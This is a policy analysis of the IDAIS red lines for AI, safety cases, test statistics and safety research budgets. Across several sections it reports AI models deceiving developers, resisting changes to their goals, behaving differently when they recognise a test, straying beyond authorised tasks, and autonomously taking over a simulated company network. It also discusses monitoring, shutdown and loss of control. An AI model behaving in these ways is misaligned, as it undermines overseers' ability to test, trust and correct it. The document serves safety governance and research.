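The signers ruled out any system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The evidence is much firmer for this red line, because testers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, which its staff had secured carefully and built with no intentional way to break in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

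The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had planned. The models would presumably succeed less often against a company with an alert security team. But the red line concerns what a system can do, and a system that can take over one well-secured company on its own can surely find less secure ones.

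The statement gives no figure for "serious" losses, so the term is open to dispute and has to be read in its ordinary sense. A criminal attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 cost about £300 million by the company's own estimate, which most people would call serious. It is less clear that taking over a single company would cause more than $1 billion in damage, California's threshold for catastrophic risk. By the ordinary meaning of "serious", these two models have crossed the red line in tests.

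As recently as July 2025, none of the Shanghai laboratory's 18 models had reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks. The two organisations used different tests, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the upward trend is clear.

The London signers warned that people with very little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They seem to have accepted that these abilities will spread, whereas the Beijing signers had wanted to prevent systems with such abilities from existing two years earlier. The priorities in Tsinghua University's summary of the London statement include protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and getting better at evaluating them.

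### Deception

The fifth Beijing red line rules out AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how capable the systems are of crossing the other four lines, or how likely they are to do so. The other four depend on this one because governments can only enforce a ban on a capability if tests reveal it, and test results are unreliable if the system misleads its testers.

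The red line on deception is narrower than a ban on lying. A system that deceives a customer about a refund does not cross it, and neither does one that fools a tester once, because the signers wrote "consistently". However, they did not mention intention, so the line could also cover a model that performs far below its real ability because testers ask the wrong questions, though few people would call that model deceptive.

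Compliance with a red line against deception is hard to verify because researchers can detect deception only when it fails, at least in part. If a system deceived its developers completely, they would not know and would report no problem. Finding no deception is therefore weak evidence of safety. The known cases show that some systems try to deceive, but not how many succeed. In the Shanghai laboratory's tests, most models were in the green zone for strategic deception, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

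### Shanghai's lines on behaviour

The signers at the Shanghai dialogue focused mainly on deception. Gu contrasts the two Chinese meetings using an image from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which a tightening headband keeps the Monkey King obedient. Gu writes that in Beijing the scientists asked the industry to put such a band on AI to prevent its misuse, while in Shanghai they concentrated on keeping very capable systems aligned with human values and under human control.

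The organisers' summary on IDAIS's website gives most space to the claim that some systems already demonstrate "the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts. Capability means that a system can do something if it tries, and propensity is how readily it tries. A signer who claims both is claiming more than the Beijing red line on deception requires, because a system crosses that line by having the capability alone.

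The signers supported the claim with several case studies. By then, researchers had published experiments in which models misled their developers, behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test, or resisted changes to their goals. In most of these, the researchers had deliberately created a conflict between the model's assigned goal and what its overseers wanted. Such experiments can show that some systems behave this way, which is all the signers claimed, but they give little idea of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Two months later, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines repeated the claim but left out the careful wording "capability and propensity".

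According to Gu's account, the signers argued that because existing systems deceive their developers, systems more intelligent than people might escape human control, or criminals might use them. This inference is plausible but not certain, since developers caught the present systems and detection methods may improve along with the models. The argument is still strong enough to justify precautions, which do not require certainty.

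The precaution on red lines was a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Concordia AI describes these lines as behavioural. This is a change from Beijing, where only one of the five red lines was about behaviour.

Companies and governments want AI systems that can break into networks, because the same skill can find weak points before a criminal does. A ban on unauthorised attacks would preserve this defensive use, which a ban on the capability would remove. An outsider could check logs and incident reports to see whether a system had carried out such an attack.

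The price is that a system's future behaviour is harder to establish than its present skill. If a system misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that *n* independent tests all turn out clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.0003 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 0.05. So even after 10,000 clean tests, a regulator can be only 95 per cent confident that the system misbehaves in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 tasks. If the system handles 100 million tasks a day, that still allows up to 30,000 violations daily. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which the Shanghai signers doubted.

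Stuart Russell has argued against starting with tests of a finished system. In a paper that Mashable quotes, he criticised companies for "after-the-fact attempts to reduce unacceptable behavior" and wanted them to build systems that are incapable of such behaviour from the outset. This explains why the Shanghai signers combined the new lines with research on safe-by-design systems. If developers could guarantee behaviour through construction, they would not have to infer it from a sample of tests, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model.

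### Objections and replies

The cyberattack results give critics of the red lines a strong argument. If a red line must never be crossed, and a developer keeps selling a system that crosses it, other developers learn that the lines have no force. OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, the British institute agreed with the rating, and GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale since November. Under the Oxford proposal, an authority would have had to shut down GPT-6.2 Astra.

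Companies already treat dangerous capabilities less absolutely than the Beijing lines do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company must add new protections. A company that reaches a threshold can continue if its protections are good enough. Defenders of the Beijing lines could take the same approach by saying that the lines apply to the product with its protections, not to the model alone.

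That would keep the red lines from being obsolete, but they would be only as strong as the protections. The Oxford signers complained that users could easily get around the safety filters of 2023. Stolen model weights would also be as dangerous as before.

The Verge Today reports a simpler reply from Russell. He says developers who cannot show that their systems will respect the red lines can comply by not building artificial general intelligence until they know how to make it safe. His position is consistent, and it answers the complaint that the lines demand the impossible, because nobody has to build the system. But it comes too late for models that already exist, which a government has to either withdraw or leave in use while relying on protections.

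The Venice signers tried to prevent this situation with early-warning thresholds. For cyberattacks, governments would have had only a few months' warning, from the first success on the small British network in April to the takeover of the hardest network. The Beijing signers wanted experts to turn all five lines into working tests before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross them, but it is too late to do that for the cyberattack line.

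Vague wording can in principle be fixed by setting numerical thresholds, which legislators often do for uncertain dangers, as California did for catastrophic risk. Choosing where to draw the line is harder because it helps some countries and companies and hurts others. A strict line on cyberattacks would most restrict whoever has the best models, and a strict line on open models would fall heavily on Chinese developers. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong supports scientific work on verification but thinks it naive to expect this work to remove politics entirely, and gives the placement of red lines as one example. Scientists can measure how close a system is to a line, but where the line should be depends partly on whom it would hurt. The Venice signers nevertheless asked for further scientific consensus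 on where to place it.

Hinton doubts that people could shut down a system much more intelligent than themselves. In his Shanghai speech, he said such a system would persuade its operators not to shut it down as easily as an adult persuades a three-year-old. The Oxford wording offers a partial defence, because a shutdown order that follows automatically when a system crosses a line leaves operators fewer decisions for the system to influence. But some people would still have to confirm the violation, and others would have to carry out the order. If Hinton is right, shutdown works only for systems that are not yet very persuasive, so governments would have to set the lines well below the level at which they expect to lose control.

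Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no authority can find every copy, and a private user with rented chips has no reason to obey an order to shut it down. The Oxford signers knew about such models, since their registration proposal named open-source copies, but they still demanded the termination of all copies, without exception.

A partial shutdown would still help. Running a frontier model for many users takes a large number of chips, so an order to the big cloud companies and hosting platforms would remove most of the capacity to run it, even if most copies survived. That might be enough against a system that is dangerous only at large scale, such as one that copies itself from server to server. It would do little against a model that helps someone build a weapon, because a single private copy is enough for that. Developers have to discover that kind of danger before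 they publish the weights, and the Oxford signers did want developers to satisfy regulators before deployment that their systems would not cross the red lines.

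## Making developers show that their systems are safe

A software company can usually release a product without permission, and a government that wants to stop it has to show that the product does harm. The signers wanted to reverse this burden of proof for the most powerful AI systems, so that developers could not release a system unless they showed it was safe. All five texts include some version of this demand.

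### How the demand changed

The IDAIS signers at Oxford set the standard at "regulators' satisfaction", which leaves each regulator to decide how much evidence is enough. They also wanted developers to tell the authorities in advance how they expected a system to behave in outside tests and after release. The next three texts do not repeat this idea, although it is useful. If a system surprises its developer, even harmlessly, the developer probably doesn't understand it well enough to vouch for it.

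In Beijing, the IDAIS signers said developers should demonstrate safety "convincingly", for instance through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. An evaluation shows what a system did on a sample of tasks, a quantitative guarantee sets an upper limit on how often it will fail, and a proof rules out failure altogether under stated assumptions. The word "or" lets developers choose among them, and they would choose evaluations because nobody can yet provide the stronger kinds of evidence for a whole frontier model.

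In the Science paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the developer write a safety case. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts and outside auditors check the case, run its own tests, and hold the developer liable if a safety claim later proved false. They thought that people who disagree about the future of AI could still accept this, because it is easy to show that a weak system is safe, so someone who expects slow progress gives up little by agreeing. But this works only if regulators accept a short case for a weak system. If every model needs hundreds of pages, sceptics would have to accept a large burden to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

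The IDAIS Venice statement sets the strictest standard. It calls for developers whose systems exceed an early-warning threshold to submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Developers may be unable to meet this standard while scientists disagree about how dangerous these systems are. The signers were more cautious about enforcement. They wrote that states "should" mandate regular testing with independent audits before release, but only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case.

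They also suggested that engineers have an individual duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. An engineer who thought a safety case was false could then refuse to sign it and cite a professional obligation. Enforcing the duty would require someone with the power to bar engineers who break it, and the signers did not say who that would be.

According to the organisers' summary on the IDAIS site, the Shanghai signers asked for rigorous evaluations, simulated attacks, and monitoring before and after release. They separately called for developing safe-by-design systems.

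### A safety case, step by step

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, safety in many industries had meant following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole plant was safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the conditions under which it holds, the objective, the argument that the system meets the objective, and the evidence. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

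Suppose a company wants to offer a coding assistant that runs only on its own servers. The company claims that the assistant has less than a 1 per cent chance per year of contributing to a cyberattack that causes serious losses. The numbers below are invented.

| Hazard | Mitigation | Evidence | Remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets help with an attack | A filter blocks 99% of attempts; staff who monitor accounts stop 95% of the rest | Simulated attacks; monitoring records | 0.5% |
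| A thief steals the weights | Strict access limits | Security audit; expert estimates | 0.2% |
| The assistant attacks another system on its own | It works in a closed environment with no internet access | Inspection; attempts to make it break out | 0.1% |

For the first hazard, the company expects 100 serious attempts a year and assumes that one in ten of those that get past both safeguards would cause serious losses:

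100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

The three risks add up to 0.8 per cent, so the claim appears to hold.

A good reviewer would ask whether the filter and the monitoring fail on the same requests. Someone clever enough to disguise a request from the filter may fool the staff too. If monitoring stops only half of the people who get past the filter, the first risk rises to 5 per cent and the total to 5.3 per cent, more than five times the limit. The company would therefore have to test its monitoring on requests that had already got past the filter. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) gives the general rule that, to learn whether a safeguard contains failures, testers have to start from cases where something has already failed. This matters because real developers rely on several layers of safeguards, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

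The estimate for theft is weaker still because it depends on expert opinion, which is a good reason to write it down so that a reviewer can challenge it. The whole case applies only while the assistant stays on the company's servers. If the company published the weights, users could remove the filter and nobody would monitor them, so the company would have to argue that the model is too weak to help with a serious attack.

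*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas a language model's behaviour varies with its instructions and changes with further training. Srivastava therefore wants each piece of evidence to have an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. The company would have to redo the first row of the table if it replaced its filter, and nearly everything if it replaced the model.

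Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method's substance. They say AI researchers typically argue at release that the finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. In aviation, engineers justify safety through careful decisions over the whole development of an aircraft, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. A safety case that a company assembles at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

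The criticism applies more to the industry than to the scientists' texts. The Oxford signers wanted demonstrations during training for the most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors involved from the start of development. But even a well-prepared safety case may not prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Hiring reviewers to attack the argument would help with that problem, provided the developer does not choose them.

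### Why tests are not enough

Tests that find no failures can only put an upper limit on a system's failure rate *p*. The chance of *n* such tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing at that confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure.

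Safety engineers often need far lower rates. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says they typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands in critical systems such as aircraft controls. Buhl and colleagues use an example target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Supporting that figure by observation alone would take some 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the developer has to use an understanding of the system to argue that it meets the target.

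Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that tests provide useful evidence about common harms but are less able to rule out rare catastrophes. A few hundred tests with no harmful response are strong evidence against a harm that would occur in 1 per cent of responses. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model responds harmfully less than once in 174 times. Test sets also tend to contain many variations on the same request, which weakens the evidence. If the requests come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 of them provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

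Skilled attackers can learn much more from each attempt. Kaur gives the example of a team that would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If one attack campaign by this team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Learning as much from a fixed list of requests, with a harm rate of one in 1,000, would take about 4,400 clean tests. But the testers first need to know their success rate, which they can measure by attacking a reference model known to have the dangerous skill. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result.

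Published results can also be hard to interpret for other reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares reports of zero or near-zero failures from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each and Google varied the number of attempts from 5 to 30. None of these numbers can simply replace *n* in the formula, and a "0%" reported without the number of trials may be rounded.

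These calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that advanced systems might not, and frontier models can now often recognise a test. How this affects their behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another study, adding or removing a model's statements that it was being tested made little difference to its answers. A clean result is therefore still some evidence when the model recognised the test, but nobody knows how much to discount it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment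 assessment for this reason.

A partial remedy requires access to the model's internals. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. An auditor who can only type questions into the finished product can't do this, which supports the demand by Bengio and colleagues for "white-box" access. They also wanted auditors to be able to remove the model's refusals by training it further, to see what it would do for someone who had stolen it.

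The Venice signers also called for auditors to have access to a developer's staff and records, where they might find test results that the company left out. Developers worry that such access will expose their secrets. Dong wants scientists from several countries to work out how to audit systems without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Until then, auditors could work on the developer's premises, as Bengio and colleagues proposed.

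### Thresholds, monitoring and liability

The Venice signers used early-warning thresholds to limit how much work developers have to do. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, so most developers would never have to write a full safety case. The threshold has to be well below the red line, because tests miss some abilities and users find ways to get more out of a model after release. In their example, Buhl and colleagues add a buffer to allow for a year of better instructions and tools and for some further training. Once these improvements have used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

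Until there were laws, Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments that specified what they would do if a model showed particular dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might promise that if a model can take over a well-secured network, only vetted security firms will get access to it. Outsiders would scrutinise these promises, and regulators would turn the best of them into rules for all companies. Without such rules, a careful company has to compete with others that promised less.

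Monitoring after release can cover far more tasks than testing can. A service that handles 100 million tasks a day completes three million in about 43 minutes. But the failures then happen in real use, and somebody has to notice them. This is a reasonable way to find minor faults, especially if the company starts with a small group of users, but it is far too dangerous for faults that could lead to a pandemic.

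The Venice signers therefore also wanted automatic checks that the assumptions of a safety case still hold, and a safe shutdown if someone uses the model outside the conditions the case covers. The coding company in the example assumed 100 serious attempts a year. If it counted 100 in the first two months, it would have to revise the case long before anyone suffered a serious loss.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to do all this well. Bengio and colleagues wanted to hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This would include harm that foreseeably results from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict, so unpredictability would no longer be an excuse. A written safety case would also show a court what the company claimed and on what evidence. But companies will prefer vague claims if false ones are punished, and no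 company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted governments to be ready to require a licence to develop the most dangerous systems.

### Safe-by-design research

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the IDAIS signers Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, sets out the best-known programme of safe-by-design research. It proposes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise description of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions fit that description. For a warehouse robot, the model would predict how the robot and the workers move, the description might require them to stay at least a metre apart, and the verifier would reject any movement that it couldn't show to be safe.

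Several signers are working on versions of this. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could then block another system's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high. Russell has long worked on systems that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to accept correction. According to Concordia AI, Dawn Song told a forum in Shanghai in July 2024 that existing safety methods were fragile under attack and called for systems with provable guarantees. Ya-Qin Zhang has also argued for "safety by design", according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

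The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several signers work, has a more limited project called SafeWork-V1. Concordia AI describes it as formal verification of code written by AI agents. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Verifying code is the most practical part of the field, because programs have exact rules and AI systems have become good at writing proofs. But a proof about code a model has written doesn't show that the model itself is safe.

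Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Engineers can vouch for very low failure rates only if they understand nearly everything about how a system works, and nobody understands a large trained model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can verify. Even this is difficult in an open world, because a component that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to recognise them, which usually requires AI.

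Another problem is that a proof concerns the model of the world, not the world itself. If the model of the warehouse leaves out a child who has wandered in, the proof does not protect the child. Nobody could list all the ways in which advice from a chatbot with millions of users may cause harm. Supporters can reply that the model can include uncertainty, and that a guarantee with known assumptions is better than a test result with unknown ones. That is convincing for factories, power grids and software. For a general assistant, the guarantee would depend on a description of harm that does not exist. Bengio's guard has the same problem, because somebody still has to tell it what harm is.

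### What developers and governments do now

| Arrangement | Who argues that the model is safe | Outside check | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' demand | Developer | Regulator and independent auditors, before release | Regulator, for the most advanced models |
| Companies' own frameworks | Developer | Voluntary | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer; the Commission can intervene later |
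| Illinois law | Developer | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer |
| Amodei's proposals | Developer | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Developer, but the government could block risky training |

Companies' safety frameworks are the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues wanted as a temporary measure. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, and at least twelve developers now have one. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article in AI Frontiers, called compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy worldwide and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. The frameworks also let developers choose the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case would also have to justify the framework, by showing why a model that stays below the framework's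 thresholds is safe.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report that was close to a full safety case, in which it argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotaging the company's work. METR reviewed the argument. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024. Feakins and colleagues describe the institute's templates for arguing that a model is too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks, or that its developer can control it even if it tries to cause harm. The templates are for others to fill in, and the institute cannot require any company to do so.

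The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the scientists' demand. Companies that sign it promise to write most of a safety case for each of their most powerful models before release, in a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. They also promise to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But the code is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it, and a company doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

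Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The law requires a yearly independent audit of large developers' safety practices, as *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the audits start only in 2028. The Oxford signers had asked for independent audits of frontier developers, so Illinois has adopted that demand almost directly. The Venice signers, however, wanted the audit before release, and with a yearly audit a model could be on sale for months before anyone outside the company examines it. At the signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president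 ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it could not show that the model was safe enough. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is how the burden of proof should work, except that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so it could equally have chosen to release the model. Two months later, again on its own judgement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber risk.

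In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed taking part of that judgement away from companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The blocking power resembles the licensing that Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to prepare, and the evaluators resemble the on-site auditors they proposed.

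David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic could afford the evaluators more easily than a new company could. But whether the law would protect Anthropic from competition depends mainly on the threshold for the strict duties. If legislators followed the Venice signers and reserved those duties for the most capable systems, a start-up that trains only small models would not have to show that they are safe.

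## Spending one third of AI research budgets on safety

A developer can write a convincing safety case only if researchers know how to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. The signers thought this knowledge was still missing and too few people were working on it. In three of the five documents, they therefore asked developers and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety.

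### Versions of the demand

| Text | Who should pay | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Leading AI developers; government agencies | A minimum of one third of developers' AI R&D; governments "in at least the same proportion" | Safety; governments would fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance |
| Beijing | AI developers and government funders | At least one third of their AI R&D budget | Safety |
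| Science paper | Major technology companies and public funders | At least one third of their AI R&D budget | Nine research areas, and "AI safety and ethical use" |
| Venice | States, philanthropists, corporations and experts | "A significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending | Independent research on safety and verification |

The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) addressed only "leading AI developers". The Beijing statement omitted "leading", so the one-third target would also apply to a start-up with one small model, though the signers were probably just being brief. Bengio and colleagues added "ethical use", which brings in work on bias and fairness and makes the target easier to reach.

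Under these versions, a company could spend its whole third on its own staff. The IDAIS signers in Venice wanted independent research and proposed global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI R&D. Their demand isn't necessarily weaker for dropping the precise share, because companies would lose control of the money.

The publisher of *Science*, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, made the demand much larger, presumably by accident. Its media release, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, mentions "at least one-third of their budgets" and omits the words "AI R&D". The difference is considerable. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for R&D. A third of all spending would be $3.2 billion, while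 a third of the R&D computing would be $1.4 billion. (Research salaries would add something to the smaller sum, but Epoch AI could not separate them from other costs.)

### Where the figure came from

The first version of the Science paper, which came out between the Oxford meeting and the publication of the meeting's statement, already contained the one-third figure (Insurance Journal, 2023). The paper's reference list gives 15 September 2023 as the access date for many web sources, so a draft was probably under way a month before the Oxford meeting. The four conveners, who were also co-authors of the paper, may well have brought the figure to the meeting.

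None of the texts explains why the share should be one third. Where Bengio and colleagues demand this share, they cite only a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, which supports the need for research but not any particular share. In favor of spending more, they argue that training bigger models will not solve these problems, and that more effort may bring progress because few people have worked on many of them. They admit that they don't know whether the research can succeed in time. In the University of Oxford's press release, Jan Brauner complained that the field treated safety and ethics "as an afterthought".

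These reasons would support 10 or 20 per cent just as well. The authors may have chosen one third simply because it is a memorable fraction that would mean a real change of direction while leaving most of the money for capabilities.

Some signers have asked for much less when speaking for themselves. Ya-Qin Zhang had endorsed one third at Oxford, in Beijing and in the Science paper. On 5 July 2024, six weeks after the paper came out, he proposed 10 per cent at a forum in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI, which hosted the event. In March, Zhang Hongjiang had asked for at least 10 or 15 per cent.

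Others at the Shanghai forum were more ambitious. The legal scholar Ji Weidong supported the one-third figure, and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a strategy in which capabilities and safety advance at a ratio of about 1:1. That ratio refers to progress rather than spending, and advancing the two equally could require very different budgets.

### What the money was for

Bengio and colleagues listed nine areas of research. They wanted breakthroughs in five of them to make AI systems reliably safe:

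- oversight and honesty, because more capable systems can produce false answers that convince the people checking them;
- robustness, because systems behave unpredictably in new situations;
- interpretability, which means understanding a model's inner workings instead of testing it by trial and error;
- inclusive development, to reduce bias and take account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect;
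- emerging problems that researchers had seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of its own reward signal or gets around its shutdown mechanism.

The other four would help governments regulate AI, or limit the harm if safety measures fail:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to predict these before training;
- tests of alignment, to find out how readily a system would use such capabilities;
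- assessment of the risks a system poses in society, where many weaknesses interact;
- resilience against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

Some of this research would benefit developers directly. Better tests, for example, would let regulators enforce red lines with a smaller safety margin, so companies could release some models they would otherwise have to hold back.

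Resilience depends partly on the other areas. Bengio and colleagues expected advanced AI to eventually get past human-made defences. Defenders would then need their own powerful AI, and someone would have to make that AI safe first.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" suggested that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments as well as grants. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy something that does not exist yet, such as a reliable detector of deception in AI models, if somebody makes it.

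### The arithmetic of one third

Suppose a developer spends $9 billion a year on research, with $0.27 billion (3 per cent) going to safety and $8.73 billion to capabilities. The developer can raise safety's share by moving money from capabilities to safety or by adding new money for safety. The sums below are in billions of dollars.

| Safety share | Safety, if the total stays at 9 | Left for capabilities | Safety, if capabilities keep 8.73 | New total |
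|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.27 | 8.73 | 0.27 | 9.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.97 | 9.70 |
| One third | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.37 | 13.10 |
| One half | 4.50 | 4.50 | 8.73 | 17.46 |

If one third of a research budget goes to safety and the rest to capabilities, safety receives 50 cents for every dollar spent on capabilities. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless call one third "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The phrase would fit better if they assumed that about another third goes to research on neither, such as applications.

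If the total budget stays the same, spending one third on safety means cutting capability research by 31 per cent, which few companies would accept. But AI budgets have been growing quickly. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, investment in training the best models was tripling every year. If this developer's budget tripled in a year, a third of the new total would be $9 billion, and capabilities would still get $18 billion, about twice as much as before. A developer whose budget is growing this fast can meet the demand without cutting anything, though it may fall behind competitors who ignore it.

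The resources could also come from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service the customers lose. In the model, if development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51 per cent. A 25 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. Also cutting capability research would lower the chance by no more than one further percentage point.

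Gan's percentages depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing improves safety, which nobody has measured. In the model, a laboratory loses little by committing a constant share to safety research before anyone knows how well that research will work, unless it also advances capabilities. This result is more useful than the percentages for assessing the one-third demand, which also calls for a constant share.

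### What counts as safety work

Much safety research also advances capabilities. For example, developers train chatbots to follow instructions using people's ratings of their answers. This reduces harmful advice and makes the chatbot a much better product, so a company could count the cost of the training as safety spending, capabilities spending, or some of each. Research on honesty and robustness, both on the Science paper's list, could also be counted either way, since customers want a model that doesn't invent facts.

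The share spent on safety also depends on whether it is measured in staff, computing or money. Suppose the developer with $9 billion employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and spends the other $8 billion on computing. If 100 of the researchers work on safety and use 2 per cent of the computing power, safety accounts for 10 per cent of the staff, 2 per cent of the computing and just under 3 per cent of the money. The signers wrote about budgets, so they meant money, but most available figures are for staff or computing.

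*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to track how AI companies use their computing power. A company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, user, model and data. It would give more weight to faster chips, classify each job as capability research or something else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen want to slow capability research, but a government could use similar records to check whether a company devotes a required minimum of its computing to safety.

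They warn that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could tell a third from a tenth, but not 3 per cent from 6.

### How much developers spend

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The estimate covers the whole field, and the number of papers is weak evidence of how much was spent on safety research.

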